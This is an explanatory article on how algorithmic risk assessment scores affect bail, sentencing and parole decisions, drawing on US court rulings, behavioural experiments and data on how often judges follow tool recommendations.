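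The court decided Sean Gordon's case the same way on the same day. Gordon had been sentenced to up to ten years in prison for a sexual offence against a fourteen-year-old. His judge had read out two risk scores, one average and one high, before choosing prison over the suspended sentence that the presentence report recommended. According to the Charles City Press article *Iowa Supreme Court affirms Charles City man’s rape sentence*, the court of appeals had ruled for Gordon by five votes to four, but he lost in the Supreme Court because his lawyer had not objected to the assessment.

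Justice Brent Appel agreed with the result in *Guise* but thought the due process argument "certainly not frivolous". He compared risk tools with the bullet-matching evidence that the FBI had promoted for years without explaining how little a match meant. In his view, a competent defence lawyer in 2017 should have known the standard criticisms of risk scores. But he acknowledged that Guise's lawyer may have decided that "the less said the better", because the plea agreement was favourable and the tool had been mentioned only in passing.

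A defence lawyer who objects to a high risk score in court preserves the issue for appeal, but also draws the judge's attention to a score the judge might otherwise have passed over. Staying silent avoids that risk but gives up the appeal on that issue.

In 2019 the Iowa Supreme Court held that judges may consider risk assessment results at sentencing because they are "pertinent information", which Iowa's sentencing statute requires judges to examine. The presentence report on the defendant, Evan Headley, included a high rating for future violence from one tool and a moderate to high rating for reoffending from another. The justices relied on the statute, a dictionary and what the tools appeared to do, because the trial court had received no evidence of the tools' accuracy. Headley also argued that his judge had not known the tools' limitations. The court said that argument needed evidence,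 and his lawyer had not objected at sentencing.

Under *Loomis*, Wisconsin requires every presentence report with a COMPAS score to list the tool's defects, whereas in Iowa the defendant has to find and prove them. The Iowa Court of Appeals (2021) later refused to consider Eric Campbell's due process complaint because nobody had raised it earlier. In *State of Iowa v. Joseph Steven Tyler Harris* (2025), the same court rejected another challenge to a risk assessment because nobody had objected.

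A defendant who objects in time still needs evidence. In *State of Iowa v. Ryan Matthew Allen*, Greer (2025) quoted a 2024 Iowa Supreme Court ruling that a judge may consider the assessment unless the defendant presents evidence of "some actual unsoundness in it". Allen, who had broken into a Dairy Queen and was serving up to ten years for robbery, objected that the Iowa Risk Revised counted him as unemployed although he worked as a prison barber. Greer replied that the tool measures risk in the community, that Allen had been out of work before his arrest, and that he had not shown that a prison job should count.

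The court of appeals ordered a new hearing for Allen in 2023 because his first judge had not used a risk assessment, which Iowa law required for setting the minimum share of his robbery sentence that he must serve. The new judge at first did not understand what the assessment meant and needed an explanatory paragraph from the corrections department. He then lowered the minimum from 65 to 60 per cent, which took six months off the minimum for a ten-year term. He credited Allen's progress in prison and what Allen had told the court, so the reduction is not evidence that the score helped.

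In *Sean Ryan Sheets v. State of Iowa* (2025), the Iowa Court of Appeals also sent a case back for resentencing, after Sheets complained that the judge had not recognised their discretion to consider the risk assessment. Iowa's appeal courts have thus been more willing to correct judges who did not consider a score than judges who may have relied on it too heavily. An omission is far easier to prove, because the statute sets out what the judge must or may consider and the record shows whether the judge did so.

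### A Kansas defendant who asked to see the answers

John Keith Walls won his appeal in Kansas, and his case differed from the Iowa cases in two ways. Walls had pleaded no contest to making a criminal threat, and state guidelines called for probation. Kansas law reserved the more intensive kind of probation, run by community corrections, for people the LSI-R rated at least a moderate risk. Walls scored high. At the hearing, his lawyer objected that Walls had no history of violence and no drug or alcohol problem, and asked to see the completed assessment. The trial judge released only the cover page, which gave totals for broad topics.

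In *State v Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals vacated Walls's sentence and ruled that the defence was entitled to see the risk assessment's questions, the answers and the points given for each, under both the sentencing statute and constitutional due process. A defendant cannot correct a wrong answer without seeing it. The court excluded proprietary material from its order because Walls had not asked for any, so the ruling does not give defendants access to a secret formula like the one in *Loomis*.

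Walls's lawyer had objected in time, while Guise's and Gordon's had not. Walls also did not need the judge to admit that the score had influenced the decision, because the statute allowed the judge to order community corrections only if the LSI-R score was at least moderate. Nobody could therefore claim that the outcome would have been exactly the same without the LSI-R.

### Who has to give reasons

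Some rules require judges to explain why they rejected a tool's advice. Under New Jersey's bail reform law, in force since 2017, a judge who sets release terms contrary to the recommendation must explain why in the release order. Kentucky's 2011 bail law similarly called for reasons from judges who departed from its default. By contrast, *Loomis* requires judges who have seen a COMPAS score to name other factors that support the sentence.

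New Jersey judges may reject the recommendation, but they must then explain why in writing. This takes more work than agreeing, and critics can quote the signed explanation if the defendant commits another crime. The requirement is well justified because written reasons let other people check whether a judge departed from the recommendation for something the tool had missed. The reasons are less useful for measuring the recommendation's influence. If a judge meant to impose strict conditions but followed a recommendation for lenient ones instead, the judge has nothing to explain, and the file looks the same as if the judge had agreed from the start.

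A 2024 Louisiana law made risk scores more than advisory in parole cases. Prisoners who could otherwise seek parole may now go before the board only if the corrections department's computerised tool rates them a low risk. ProPublica later reported on Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old in a wheelchair whom the tool had rated a moderate risk. Two months before his hearing, prison officials wrote to tell him that he was no longer eligible, so the board never considered whether his age and health mattered more than the score.

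## Experiments with hypothetical cases, including a test of the warnings

Experiments with hypothetical cases help estimate how a risk score affects decisions. Researchers give the same cases to many people, show the score to only some of them, and compare the decisions. They can test a written warning in the same way, by showing it to only some participants. Appeal records cannot show what a judge would have decided without the score, because a court sentences each defendant only once.

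In these experiments, people usually moved their estimates of risk towards the score but changed yes-or-no answers less often. The Loomis warnings had no effect on bail decisions when researchers tested them on members of the public. In an experiment with judges, the same risk information made incarceration more likely for a poor defendant and less likely for a richer one.

### Testing the Loomis warnings

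*Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested the Wisconsin warnings on 878 lay people in the United States who had jury experience. They considered fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. In the basic version, participants first decided without the computer's prediction and then saw it. The researchers recorded how likely participants thought a new crime was, how confident they were, and whether they would grant bail.

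The warnings changed the estimates and the confidence but not the bail decisions. Participants also got no better at picking out the defendants who had reoffended. The researchers then varied the experiment to see whether a different warning or a different procedure would work, as Max Planck Law's *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* sets out:

| Version | Effect of the warnings on bail decisions |
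|---|---|
| Court's warnings, after a first decision without the prediction | None |
| Warnings in plainer language | Essentially none |
| Plainer language, plus information about the predictions' low accuracy | Essentially none |
| Court's warnings, with no first decision | None |
| More cases involving violent crime | None |
| Feedback on each defendant and a reward for accuracy | Small and only weakly significant |
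| Feedback, reward and strong graphical warnings | Significant: participants followed the prediction less, and did so when it was closer to the truth |

The warnings also made no difference in the version with no first decision. That version matters because people who have already given an answer may stick to it out of consistency, so a later prediction or warning might have little effect. It is also closer to what happens in court, because a Wisconsin judge reads the presentence report, including the score, before announcing any sentence.

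A warning can change someone's estimate of risk without changing the decision. If a participant refuses bail whenever the risk seems higher than 50 per cent, and a warning lowers the estimate from 80 to 70 per cent, the participant still refuses bail. A judge choosing a prison term has many more options, so the same ten-point drop might take some months off the sentence. The Wisconsin court wrote its warnings for sentencing, so a test on bail decisions could miss some of their effect.

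Even a warning that reduced the score's influence might not improve decisions. In *Loomis*, the court left judges to correct the tool's errors and upheld the sentence partly because the score had supposedly made no difference. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) points out that a risk tool can improve sentences, as the court hoped, only if it influences them. A useful warning would therefore have to make judges discount the wrong scores while still following the right ones.

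The strong graphical warnings had the opposite effect, leading participants to reject good predictions as well as bad ones, and the good ones to a greater extent. A general warning doesn't identify which predictions are wrong, so people who respond by rejecting more of them have to guess. Guessing would explain why participants rejected both kinds, but not why the good ones were affected more. The effect also appeared only after the researchers had tried several other versions, which made it more likely that one would produce a significant result by chance. This is a good reason to test a stronger warning before adopting it, but weak evidence that strong warnings generally backfire.

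### How often people changed their answers

A warning can only reduce influence that the score already has. *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019) had earlier measured that influence without the Wisconsin warnings and found it small.

The researchers recruited 103 people online in the United States, about three-quarters of whom said they had served on a jury. Each participant read short descriptions of fifty defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each would commit another crime within two years. The participant then saw a computer program's prediction for the same defendant and could change their answer. The researchers had built the program as a stand-in for COMPAS, and they told participants that it was right 68 per cent of the time.

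Participants changed 390 of their 5,150 predictions, or 7.6 per cent. They switched to the program's answer 340 times and away from it 50 times, which raised their rate of agreement with it from 71.7 to 77.3 per cent. They had already agreed with the program in most cases before they saw its prediction, so the final answers alone could make them seem to have relied on it more than they did. Their accuracy rose slightly, from 60.2 to 61.6 per cent, and stayed below the program's.

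The study's design may partly explain why the influence was small. Participants had already committed to an answer, and the researchers acknowledge that the 68 per cent figure may have discouraged them from taking the advice seriously.

When participants in the experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues disagreed with the program, they were somewhat more likely to give way to a harsh prediction than to a lenient one. At first they disagreed with 1,149 of its predictions of no new crime and 309 of its predictions of a new crime. Seeing the advice cut the first group of disagreements by 18 per cent and the second by 26 per cent. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the program had more effect when it predicted no new crime. Participants did switch to that answer 260 times and to the harsher one 130 times, but they had many more chances to switch towards leniency because they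 had started out more pessimistic than the program.

The researchers also tried to make people follow the advice more often. Telling participants after each case whether the defendant had reoffended made no clear difference, nor did paying them for correct predictions. Paying them for agreeing with the program roughly doubled the share of answers they changed. With only twenty people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of feedback or of payment for accuracy.

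In the experiment, rewarding participants for agreeing with the program changed their behaviour more than telling them whether it had been right. Judges receive no bonus for agreeing with a score, but agreeing can spare them a written explanation or public criticism. Pressures like these could matter more than anything a judge learns about a tool's accuracy.

### Estimates of risk moved much further

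Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked for percentages and found that scores had much more influence. They recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for online work. Each participant read profiles of 25 felony defendants and estimated each defendant's chance of missing court or being arrested again if released. One group saw only the profiles, and the other also saw a score from a model they had trained on past cases.

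For each defendant, they calculated the score's influence as

influence = (*t* − *c*) / (*r* − *c*)

where *c* is the average estimate from people who did not see the score, *t* is the average from people who did, and *r* is the score itself. If people estimate 30 per cent without the score, the score is 50 per cent and people who see it estimate 42 per cent, the influence is 12 divided by 20, or 0.6. A value of 0 means that people ignored the score, and 1 means that they adopted it. The average was 0.61, so participants gave the score more weight than their own judgement.

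That is compatible with the 7.6 per cent in the earlier experiment. Someone who moves from 30 to 42 per cent has moved most of the way to the score, but would still answer "no" when asked whether the defendant will reoffend. Green and Chen also showed the score and the profile together, so their participants had not already committed to an answer.

The score's influence depended partly on the defendant's race. When the score was higher than the estimate people made without it, its influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. Participants also went above the score in 30 per cent of their estimates for black defendants, compared with 22 per cent for white defendants. This second gap arose mostly because participants added risk for past arrests, convictions and missed court dates, which the model had already counted and which were more common among the black defendants.

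### Asking people to decide first

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a later experiment with 1,156 participants, Green and Chen compared five ways of presenting a bail score against giving no score. The most accurate group made their own estimate first and revised it after seeing the score, but the gain was small. On a scale where 1 is perfect, this group scored 0.782, compared with 0.774 for people who saw the score from the start and 0.750 for people who never saw one.

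The effect on racial disparity was much larger. When the score was higher than people's unaided estimates, the difference in its influence on estimates for black and white defendants fell from 0.38 to 0.07. This is stronger evidence for changing the order in which judges receive information than the other experiments provide for warning them. A court could ask judges to write down their intended decision before seeing the score, which would also leave a record of what the score changed.

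Feedback made participants' estimates worse. Those who learned the outcome after every estimate scored 0.751, almost the same as people who weren't given a risk score. Many who got feedback began giving extreme answers such as 0 per cent, apparently because every outcome was either yes or no.

The *Loomis* court expected judges to use discretion in assessing each defendant's score, which requires some ability to tell a good score from a bad one. Green and Chen found little sign of this ability in their participants, who failed under all five presentations to judge how accurate the score had been on the cases they saw. Under three of the presentations, participants relied on the score less when it was more accurate, much like those who saw Engel and Grgić-Hlača's graphical warnings.

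However, this test is hard to pass. A score of 30 per cent may be sensible for a defendant who then happens to reoffend, but the researchers' measure counts it as a poor prediction. Even an experienced judge could not reliably spot such errors in advance. A judge might spot an important fact that the tool leaves out, but these profiles contained almost no such facts.

### How much weight risk receives

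A score can change a judge's decision by changing the judge's estimate of the risk, or by leading the judge to give risk more weight against other considerations, such as the defendant's liberty or the harm that jail does to a family. Courts adopt scores to inform the estimate, and if scores also led judges to give risk more weight, that would amount to a change in bail policy without a vote.

Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tried to separate the effect of scores on risk estimates from their effect on decisions. Of their 2,140 participants, 1,040 worked on bail cases and the rest on government loans. In the bail task, most participants chose whether to release or detain 30 defendants, while a smaller group estimated the risk for 40. Some people in each group saw a score. The researchers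 asked different people for estimates and decisions because asking about risk would have drawn attention to it.

Each extra ten percentage points of estimated risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 when participants saw no score and by 2.39 when they saw one. Seeing the score made detention about six percentage points less likely for a defendant with an estimated risk of 30 per cent, and about nine points more likely for one with an estimated risk of 60 per cent.

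Participants who saw the score detained 42.1 per cent of defendants, slightly fewer than the 44.5 per cent detained by participants who did not see it. But the gap in detention rates between black and white defendants grew from 8.8 to 10.4 percentage points. Based on simulations, the researchers attributed the wider gap to the extra weight participants gave to risk when they saw the score.

Green and Chen's method may exaggerate the extra weight people gave to risk when they saw a score. They did not know how risky each decision-maker thought a defendant was, so they used the average estimate from the other group. Without a score, people's private estimates probably vary a lot around that average, which would weaken the link between the average and any one person's decision. A score gives everyone the same starting point, so it could strengthen that link even if nobody cared more about risk.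 Green and Chen say their data rule out a related explanation, that the score simply made people more confident in their estimates.

Participants did not seem to notice the change. Those who saw the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk, even though risk had a stronger effect on their own decisions. In the experiment with 554 people, by contrast, participants could tell in general how strongly the score had influenced them. A judge may therefore be able to say roughly how closely a sentence followed a score without realising that the score made public safety seem more important.

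### Judges and a poor defendant

Sentencing experiments are rarer. Green and Chen describe one in which 83 law students gave a high-risk defendant a longer sentence, and a low-risk defendant a shorter one, when they saw a risk assessment. This is consistent with people simply following the score.

Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), in *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, found something less expected among 340 judges with sentencing experience. Each judge read one of four versions of a drug case and chose probation, jail or prison. In two versions the defendant was a casual construction labourer who had dropped out of high school, and in the other two he was a computer technician with a degree. One version for each man included risk assessment information, and it was the same for both. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment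 instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* gives the resulting chances of jail or prison:

| Defendant | Without risk information | With risk information |
|---|---|---|
| Relatively poor | 45.8% | 61.2% |
| Relatively affluent | 59.5% | 44.4% |

The information raised the poor man's chance of incarceration by about 15 percentage points and lowered the richer man's by about the same amount. The average for the two men stayed at about 53 per cent, so a court could not detect these changes from its overall incarceration rate alone.

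Skeem and colleagues suggest that judges may see poverty as a reason for leniency when they think about blame, but as a sign of danger when they think about future crime. Risk information could shift their attention from blame to future crime. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers came to it after seeing the results. They had tentatively expected wealth to affect sentences in the same way with or without risk information.

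If the judges were evenly split, about 85 read each version, so each 15-point shift is only a rough estimate. The reversal between the two men is better supported because it draws on all four groups. The researchers also chose a borderline case with a medium-risk defendant, where judges have the most freedom, and they warn that the effect is probably weaker in real courtrooms.

They add that seeing a score could affect how a judge views a defendant even if the judge openly rejects the score. Their experiment did not test this. If they are right, telling judges that a score is only advisory would not fully protect defendants, because a judge might never notice the score's influence.

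### From online volunteers to judges

Green and Chen take the lay experiments seriously because judges show many of the same cognitive and racial biases as other people, and because participants in similar online experiments have behaved much like judges who use scores in practice. The second reason is weaker, since judges and volunteers could reach similar results for different reasons. Experience may not help much, since Green and Chen also cite evidence that experts use algorithmic forecasts less effectively than lay people do.

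Grgić-Hlača and colleagues argue that lay people are a better choice for an experiment, because judges have different amounts of experience with scores and come from courts with different attitudes to jail. But random assignment spreads those differences across the groups, as it did in the experiment with 340 judges. Recruiting enough judges is probably a bigger obstacle.

Lay people are a particularly poor guide to why judges reject scores, because they have no colleagues who distrust the tool and no memory of a case in which it was badly wrong. Few studies had examined why judges may not regularly follow pretrial scores, so Knes, Lowder and colleagues (2025) studied people who work in the criminal-legal system in *Multi-study examination of criminal-legal professionals' use of risk assessments*.

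Experiments with hypothetical cases could make a score look more or less influential than it is in court. They would exaggerate its influence because a short profile gives the reader little else to go on, while a judge may also hear from the lawyers and see the defendant. But nobody will blame an online volunteer for releasing someone who goes on to commit a violent crime, so the experiments leave out one of the main reasons a judge might defer to a high score. Randomised trials in working courts avoid both problems.

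The mismatch between experimental and real decisions is less serious for bail than for sentencing. Participants in the 2021 experiment spent an average of 19 minutes on the whole task, which included 30 or 40 cases, and real bail decisions can also take only a few minutes. Sentencing judges usually have a full presentence report and more time to think.

Judges might take the Loomis warnings more seriously than Engel and Grgić-Hlača's volunteers did, because the warnings carry the authority of a higher court and the volunteers had no duty to obey one. But judges also see the same warnings in every presentence report with a COMPAS score, and may stop reading them. A better test would be to give judges the same sentencing case with and without the warnings and ask them for a sentence in months.

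## Counts of how often judges follow or override recommendations

Judges often depart from the recommendations that come with risk scores, sometimes to be harsher and sometimes more lenient. Among people charged with violent felonies in New York City, judges denied release on recognizance to 70 per cent of those for whom the city's tool recommended it. In a large county in the Southeast, judges released more than half of the people whom pretrial officers wanted detained. These counts cover thousands of real decisions, unlike the experiments with hypothetical cases, but they show only how often judges agreed with the recommendations, not whether the recommendations influenced them.

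### A quarter of a million arraignments in New York City

*Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) compares the assessment's recommendations with judges' decisions in 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. At an arraignment, usually within 24 hours of the arrest, a New York judge can release the defendant on recognizance, order supervised release, set bail or order detention (remand). The count leaves out people ticketed to come to court later and people whose cases ended at the arraignment.

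New York City's tool predicts only whether someone will return to court, because New York does not let judges detain people to protect the public. According to the New York City Criminal Justice Agency's *Guide to Pretrial Release Assessment* (2026), the tool uses eight factors, chosen after an analysis of 1.6 million cases. Everyone starts with 25 points, and points are deducted for factors such as past warrants, recent convictions, a pending case or frequent changes of address.

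A score of 19 or more always leads to a recommendation of release on recognizance, and a score of 11 or less never does. For scores in between, the recommendation depends on the charge and is strictest for violent felonies. That strictness is a policy choice that the statistics don't support, since released defendants charged with violent felonies are more likely than others to return to court.

The tool recommended recognizance for 88 per cent of people, and judges granted it to 63 per cent. The results varied widely by charge:

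| Charge | Tool recommended recognizance | Judges granted it, all cases | Granted when recommended | Granted when the tool advised against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 25% | 30% | 4% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 42% | 51% | 11% |
| Misdemeanour | 92% | 78% | 83% | 25% |

Overrides did not always lead to jail. Among people charged with violent felonies whom the tool recommended for release on their own recognizance, judges ordered supervised release for 29 per cent and set bail or ordered remand for 41 per cent.

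Judges agreed with 83 per cent of the tool's release recommendations for misdemeanours and 30 per cent for violent felonies. The tool recommended release on recognizance for most people in every category, so the agreement rate was bound to be close to the share of all defendants whom judges released this way. Judges who had never seen a score, but were equally lenient about misdemeanours and equally strict about violent felonies, would have produced much the same gap, so it does not show that judges trusted the tool more for misdemeanours. State law also contributed to the gap, because a 2019 reform abolished cash bail for most misdemeanours and nonviolent felonies.

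The last two columns of the table show that people charged with violent felonies received recognizance in 30 per cent of cases when the tool recommended it and in only 4 per cent when it advised against it. Judges' decisions were therefore correlated with the recommendations. That could be because judges read the recommendations, or because they read the same criminal records the tool uses.

### What judges weighted more heavily than the tool

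Goh and colleagues found that several facts the tool had already counted made judges less likely to follow a recommendation of recognizance. These included two or more warrants in the past five years, a conviction in the past year and a pending case. People with no current address were also much less likely to receive the recommended release than people who had spent at least three years at their last two addresses. The researchers conclude that judges gave too much weight to these factors, since the tool had taken points off for them and still recommended release.

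That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison does not fully establish it. People with past warrants have lower scores than others whom the tool recommends for release, and they miss court more often. *Redesigning NYC's Pretrial Release Assessment* (ideas42, 2021) reproduces a sample of the city's form, which gives the return rate as 93 out of 100 for people with 25 points and 82 out of 100 for people with 19 or 20. The chance of a missed date more than doubles between those scores, even though the tool always recommends release for both groups. A judge who is warier of the lower scores is responding to a real difference, although perhaps too strongly.

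The results for people with the full 25 points are better evidence that judges disagree with the tool. These people had lost no points for warrants, convictions, pending cases or housing, and Goh and colleagues cite a later study in which 96 per cent of those released attended every court date. Yet judges granted recognizance to only 39 per cent of people with the full score who were charged with a violent felony. Few of those refusals can be the result of judges overrating a criminal record. The charge probably explains many of them, since judges followed 48 per cent of the release recommendations in violent felony assault cases but 11 per cent in cases involving firearms and other weapons.

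How often judges followed the recommendations also varied by race. The tool recommended recognizance for almost the same share of Black, Hispanic and white people charged with violent felonies, between 77 and 78 per cent. When it did, judges granted recognizance to 26 per cent of Black people, 32 per cent of Hispanic people and 43 per cent of white people. They set bail for 44, 39 and 29 per cent respectively.

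After the researchers controlled for charge, criminal history, housing, borough and other characteristics, the gap between Black and white people in receiving recognizance fell from 17 percentage points to 9, and the gap in bail fell from 15 points to 6. The controls were fairly coarse because the data grouped robbery, sex offences, homicide and kidnapping together and covered criminal history only as far as the tool did. The remaining gap could reflect biased treatment, differences between cases that the data missed, or both.

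The part of the gap that disappeared also matters, because if judges give past convictions or unstable housing more weight than they deserve as predictors of missed court dates, the extra weight falls more heavily on groups in which these factors are more common. Green and Chen's online volunteers similarly gave too much weight to past arrests. Goh and colleagues say their results do not necessarily indicate overt racial bias, but still call the outcomes inequitable.

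The gap between men and women was larger than the adjusted racial gap. In violent felony cases where recognizance was recommended, women were 17 percentage points more likely than men to receive it, after controlling for other factors.

### Boroughs and individual judges

All five boroughs use the same tool, but judges in some followed it much more often than judges in others. When the tool recommended release on recognizance for nonviolent felonies, judges granted it in 72 per cent of cases in the Bronx, 58 per cent in Brooklyn and between 39 and 43 per cent in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. For violent felonies, the rate varied less, from 27 to 33 per cent. Across all charges, after controls, Bronx judges were 11 percentage points more likely than Staten Island judges to follow a release recommendation, and Brooklyn judges 9 points more likely.

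Bronx judges were also the most likely to grant recognizance when the tool advised against it. They did so in a third of such nonviolent felony cases, compared with 3 to 9 per cent in the other boroughs, and in half of such misdemeanour cases. They were more lenient on these charges, and an agreement rate based only on release recommendations overstates how closely lenient judges follow the tool.

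Judges' agreement with recommendations also changed over time even when no new tool was introduced. In Queens, the share of release recommendations that judges followed in violent felony cases fell from 38 per cent in 2021 to 27 per cent in 2023, while in Staten Island it rose from 26 to 35 per cent. Different policies in the boroughs' prosecution offices might explain some of the variation, but Goh and colleagues did not design their study to test this.

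In a study by the research organisation RAND, 15 per cent of judges followed release recommendations less than 40 per cent of the time, while 22 per cent followed them more than 70 per cent of the time (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024, *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*). The American Constitution Society (2018) also reported "tremendous variation" between judges in two states. Whether a defendant with a favourable recommendation is released may therefore depend heavily on which judge hears the case.

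Judges in the RAND study often departed from a recommendation because they penalised criminal history and the grade of the charge more than the tool did. A judge's age, previous occupation and area also helped predict how often they followed the tool. But half of the variation was unrelated to anything the researchers knew about the judges.

RAND found that judges who followed the recommendations at a high rate released more than three times as many defendants as judges who followed them at a low rate. The reoffending rate did not differ between defendants assigned to the two groups of judges. Racial disparities in detention were smaller among judges who followed the recommendations more often.

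Anwar and colleagues measured reoffending among everyone assigned to each group of judges, including the people the judges detained. If they had counted only released defendants, strict judges might have looked better just because they released only the safest people. Counting everyone avoids this form of the selective labels problem, provided that the two groups of judges were assigned similar defendants.

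The result is surprising because people in jail cannot commit crimes in the community, so one might expect releasing three times as many to lead to more crime. Perhaps the additional people the lenient judges released rarely reoffended. Or jail may have prevented some crimes at first but made later ones more likely. *Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix*, a 2024 article by Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues, cites research in which pretrial detention increased the likelihood of new arrests. The first explanation would support the tool's choice of whom to release, while the second would support releasing more people whether or not a tool recommended it.

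Anwar and colleagues conclude that judges who rarely followed the recommendations could release more people, with no effect on public safety, by following them more often. That inference is reasonable if the additional people released would resemble those whom other judges already release. The finding is weaker evidence that the score itself is useful, because judges who agree with most release recommendations may just be lenient, like those in the Bronx.

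### How the recommendation changes the count

Bechtel and colleagues found the opposite pattern from New York when they studied 8,486 cases from 2017 and 2018 in a county that used the PSA. Judges' decisions matched the recommendation in 53 per cent of cases. Pretrial officers recommended detention for 78 per cent of defendants, but judges detained only 39 per cent. In more than nine in ten overrides, the judge released someone whom an officer had recommended detaining.

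An agreement rate of 53 per cent is not much higher than chance. If the judges had detained the same share of defendants at random, their decisions would still have matched the officers' recommendations in about 44 per cent of cases.

In this county, the officers added detention recommendations themselves, because the tool's grid, the Release Conditions Matrix, did not include detention. They recommended it for 52 per cent of the people with the lowest possible score for missing court, and judges detained 14 per cent of that group. By overriding the officers, judges may often have moved closer to what the score implied.

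Earlier research had more often found judges to be stricter than the tool. Copp, Blomberg and colleagues studied a large southeastern county that used a tool from Virginia in *Pretrial risk assessment instruments in practice* (2022). According to Bechtel and colleagues, judges there agreed with the tool's recommendations in less than half of cases and tended to choose more restrictive conditions.

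Comparing override rates between places is risky because each place writes its own recommendations. *Pretrial Decision-Making Matrices* studied the grids used to make recommendations in 29 Indiana counties that had the same risk assessment tool. It found that the grids gave the current charge more weight than the risk score, so a judge who overrides a recommendation there may be disagreeing about the charge.

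How often judges appear to follow release recommendations depends partly on how many the tool makes. New York City's previous tool, used from 2003 to 2019, recommended recognizance for about 35 per cent of people, while the current one recommends it for 88 per cent. Suppose a judge grants recognizance to 63 of every 100 defendants, the average in the recent study. If the old tool recommended it for 35 of those 63, the judge followed every release recommendation. If the new tool recommends it for all 63 and for 25 others, a judge making the same decisions follows only 72 per cent of its release recommendations and appears to override the rest.

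### Whether the judge looked at the score

Goh and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement they measured may be largely coincidental, because they know that judges received the recommendations but not whether judges considered them. A judge could agree with the tool after weighing the same facts independently. A judge who overrode a recommendation by setting bail may not have looked at it, and so may not have deliberately rejected it.

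The second possibility is realistic. ideas42, a behavioural design organisation that helped to redesign New York's form, interviewed 21 of the city's judges about the older version. It concluded that judges might ignore the form, or read the facts on it and disregard the recommendation. The form was one sheet in a packet of papers, and the hearing had no set time for discussing it. But prosecutors made their requests aloud, and ideas42 thought these probably became the starting point for judges' decisions.

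The new form gives the recommendation more space and puts it at the bottom, because many judges flip through the packet from the bottom right-hand corner. It also has a sentence giving the chance of return, such as "87 out of 100", and shows how the defendant compares with others. These changes may have led more judges to notice the recommendation. But judges have used the new form since January 2020, including throughout the period that Goh and colleagues studied, and agreement in felony cases remained low.

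In the hearings that *Bond Court Observations* describes, the judge asks a pretrial officer to read out the PSA scores before the prosecution speaks. An observer can therefore be sure that the judge had a chance to hear the scores, but it is harder to tell how the judge used them. *Some Observations Pretrial Hearings Before and After the PFA* reports that in four Illinois counties, before a 2023 reform, judges gave no reasons for between 49 and 88 per cent of their bond decisions.

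Goh and colleagues suggest observing courtrooms or surveying judges to find out how often judges refer to the assessment. Either method would help separate deliberate overrides from accidental ones, though neither would measure the score's influence.

### Overrides that the law may require

Goh and colleagues treat low agreement as a problem that calls for training and reform, but they accept that judges should sometimes depart from the tool. Some judges could reply that they are following the law, because New York requires them to consider a list of factors, several of which the tool leaves out. Since 2022, these have included, in all cases, any history of using or possessing a firearm and whether the alleged crime caused serious harm.

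State law allows bail only to make sure that defendants return to court, but it also requires judges to consider facts that seem to concern danger. In a July 2023 opinion about a man accused of shooting at three people, Bronx judge Jeffrey Zimmerman reasoned that the only way to reconcile the two was to assume that the legislature believed dangerous people were less likely to return (*'A Confusing Mess'*). On that reading, a judge who sets bail in a gun case despite a high score is doing what the statute requires.

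This reading of the statute is hard to dismiss, but its claim about defendants conflicts with the evidence. Goh and colleagues cite research which found that people facing felony weapons charges were more likely than others to attend court, after controlling for other factors. They argue that the law ultimately requires judges to choose what is needed to secure the defendant's return, so a factor with no proven connection to court attendance should not lead to bail. They admit that the statute is ambiguous.

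The 2022 changes probably explain only a small part of the disagreement. In 2021, judges followed 14 per cent of release recommendations in violent felony cases involving firearms and other weapons. By 2023 the figure was 10 per cent. Judges already had to consider the charge under the old wording, so most of the overrides in these cases would probably have occurred without the changes.

A stronger legal argument for overrides is that judges must consider each defendant individually. In 2025, in *People ex rel. Kon v. Maginley-Liddie*, New York's highest court ruled that a judge had wrongly detained a defendant without following the required steps. The New York State Unified Court System's *Reasons for a Securing Order* offers judges wording for complying with the ruling. Judges must decide whether the defendant poses a risk of flight, consider the listed factors and give substantive reasons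 for their choice. The list does not mention the risk assessment, though judges may consider other circumstances relevant to flight. A judge who adopted every recommendation without looking further would have a 100% agreement rate but would neglect the duty to consider each defendant individually.

After volunteer observers criticised Cook County judges in Chicago for detaining people with low PSA scores, the chief judge's office defended judges' discretion, replying that there was "no mandated number or quota for detentions or release", according to WTTW News' *Cook County Judges Often Detain Pretrial Defendants Deemed a Low Risk* (2026). The office is right that no particular rate of detention or release proves a failure to apply the law. But discretion does not explain why New York defendants with the same recommendation and similar cases fared better in the Bronx than in Staten Island,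 when judges in both boroughs apply the same statute.

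## Randomised trials in working courts

In a randomised trial, judges receive risk scores for a random selection of cases, so if their decisions in those cases differ from the rest by too much to be luck, the difference must come from the scores. Researchers have published results from two trials of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in real bail decisions, one in Dane County, Wisconsin, and one in four Utah counties. In both places, judges who received the PSA were five or six percentage points more likely to decide as it recommended. Overall use of cash bail stayed the same in Dane County and fell in Utah.

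### Odd and even case numbers

Imai and colleagues describe the Dane County experiment as the first real-world randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions in criminal courts. Experiments in Manhattan and Philadelphia had tested bail guidelines decades earlier.

A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and prosecutors could not manipulate the numbers. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even. The researchers therefore also know what the tool would have recommended in the odd-numbered cases, where the judge decided without it. Counts from ordinary courts, like those in New York City, have no such comparison group.

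Staff assigned cases in this way from the middle of 2017 until the end of 2019. The published results cover only the first twelve months, which account for about 40 per cent of the cases in the trial. They include only each person's first arrest in that period, which leaves 1,891 cases.

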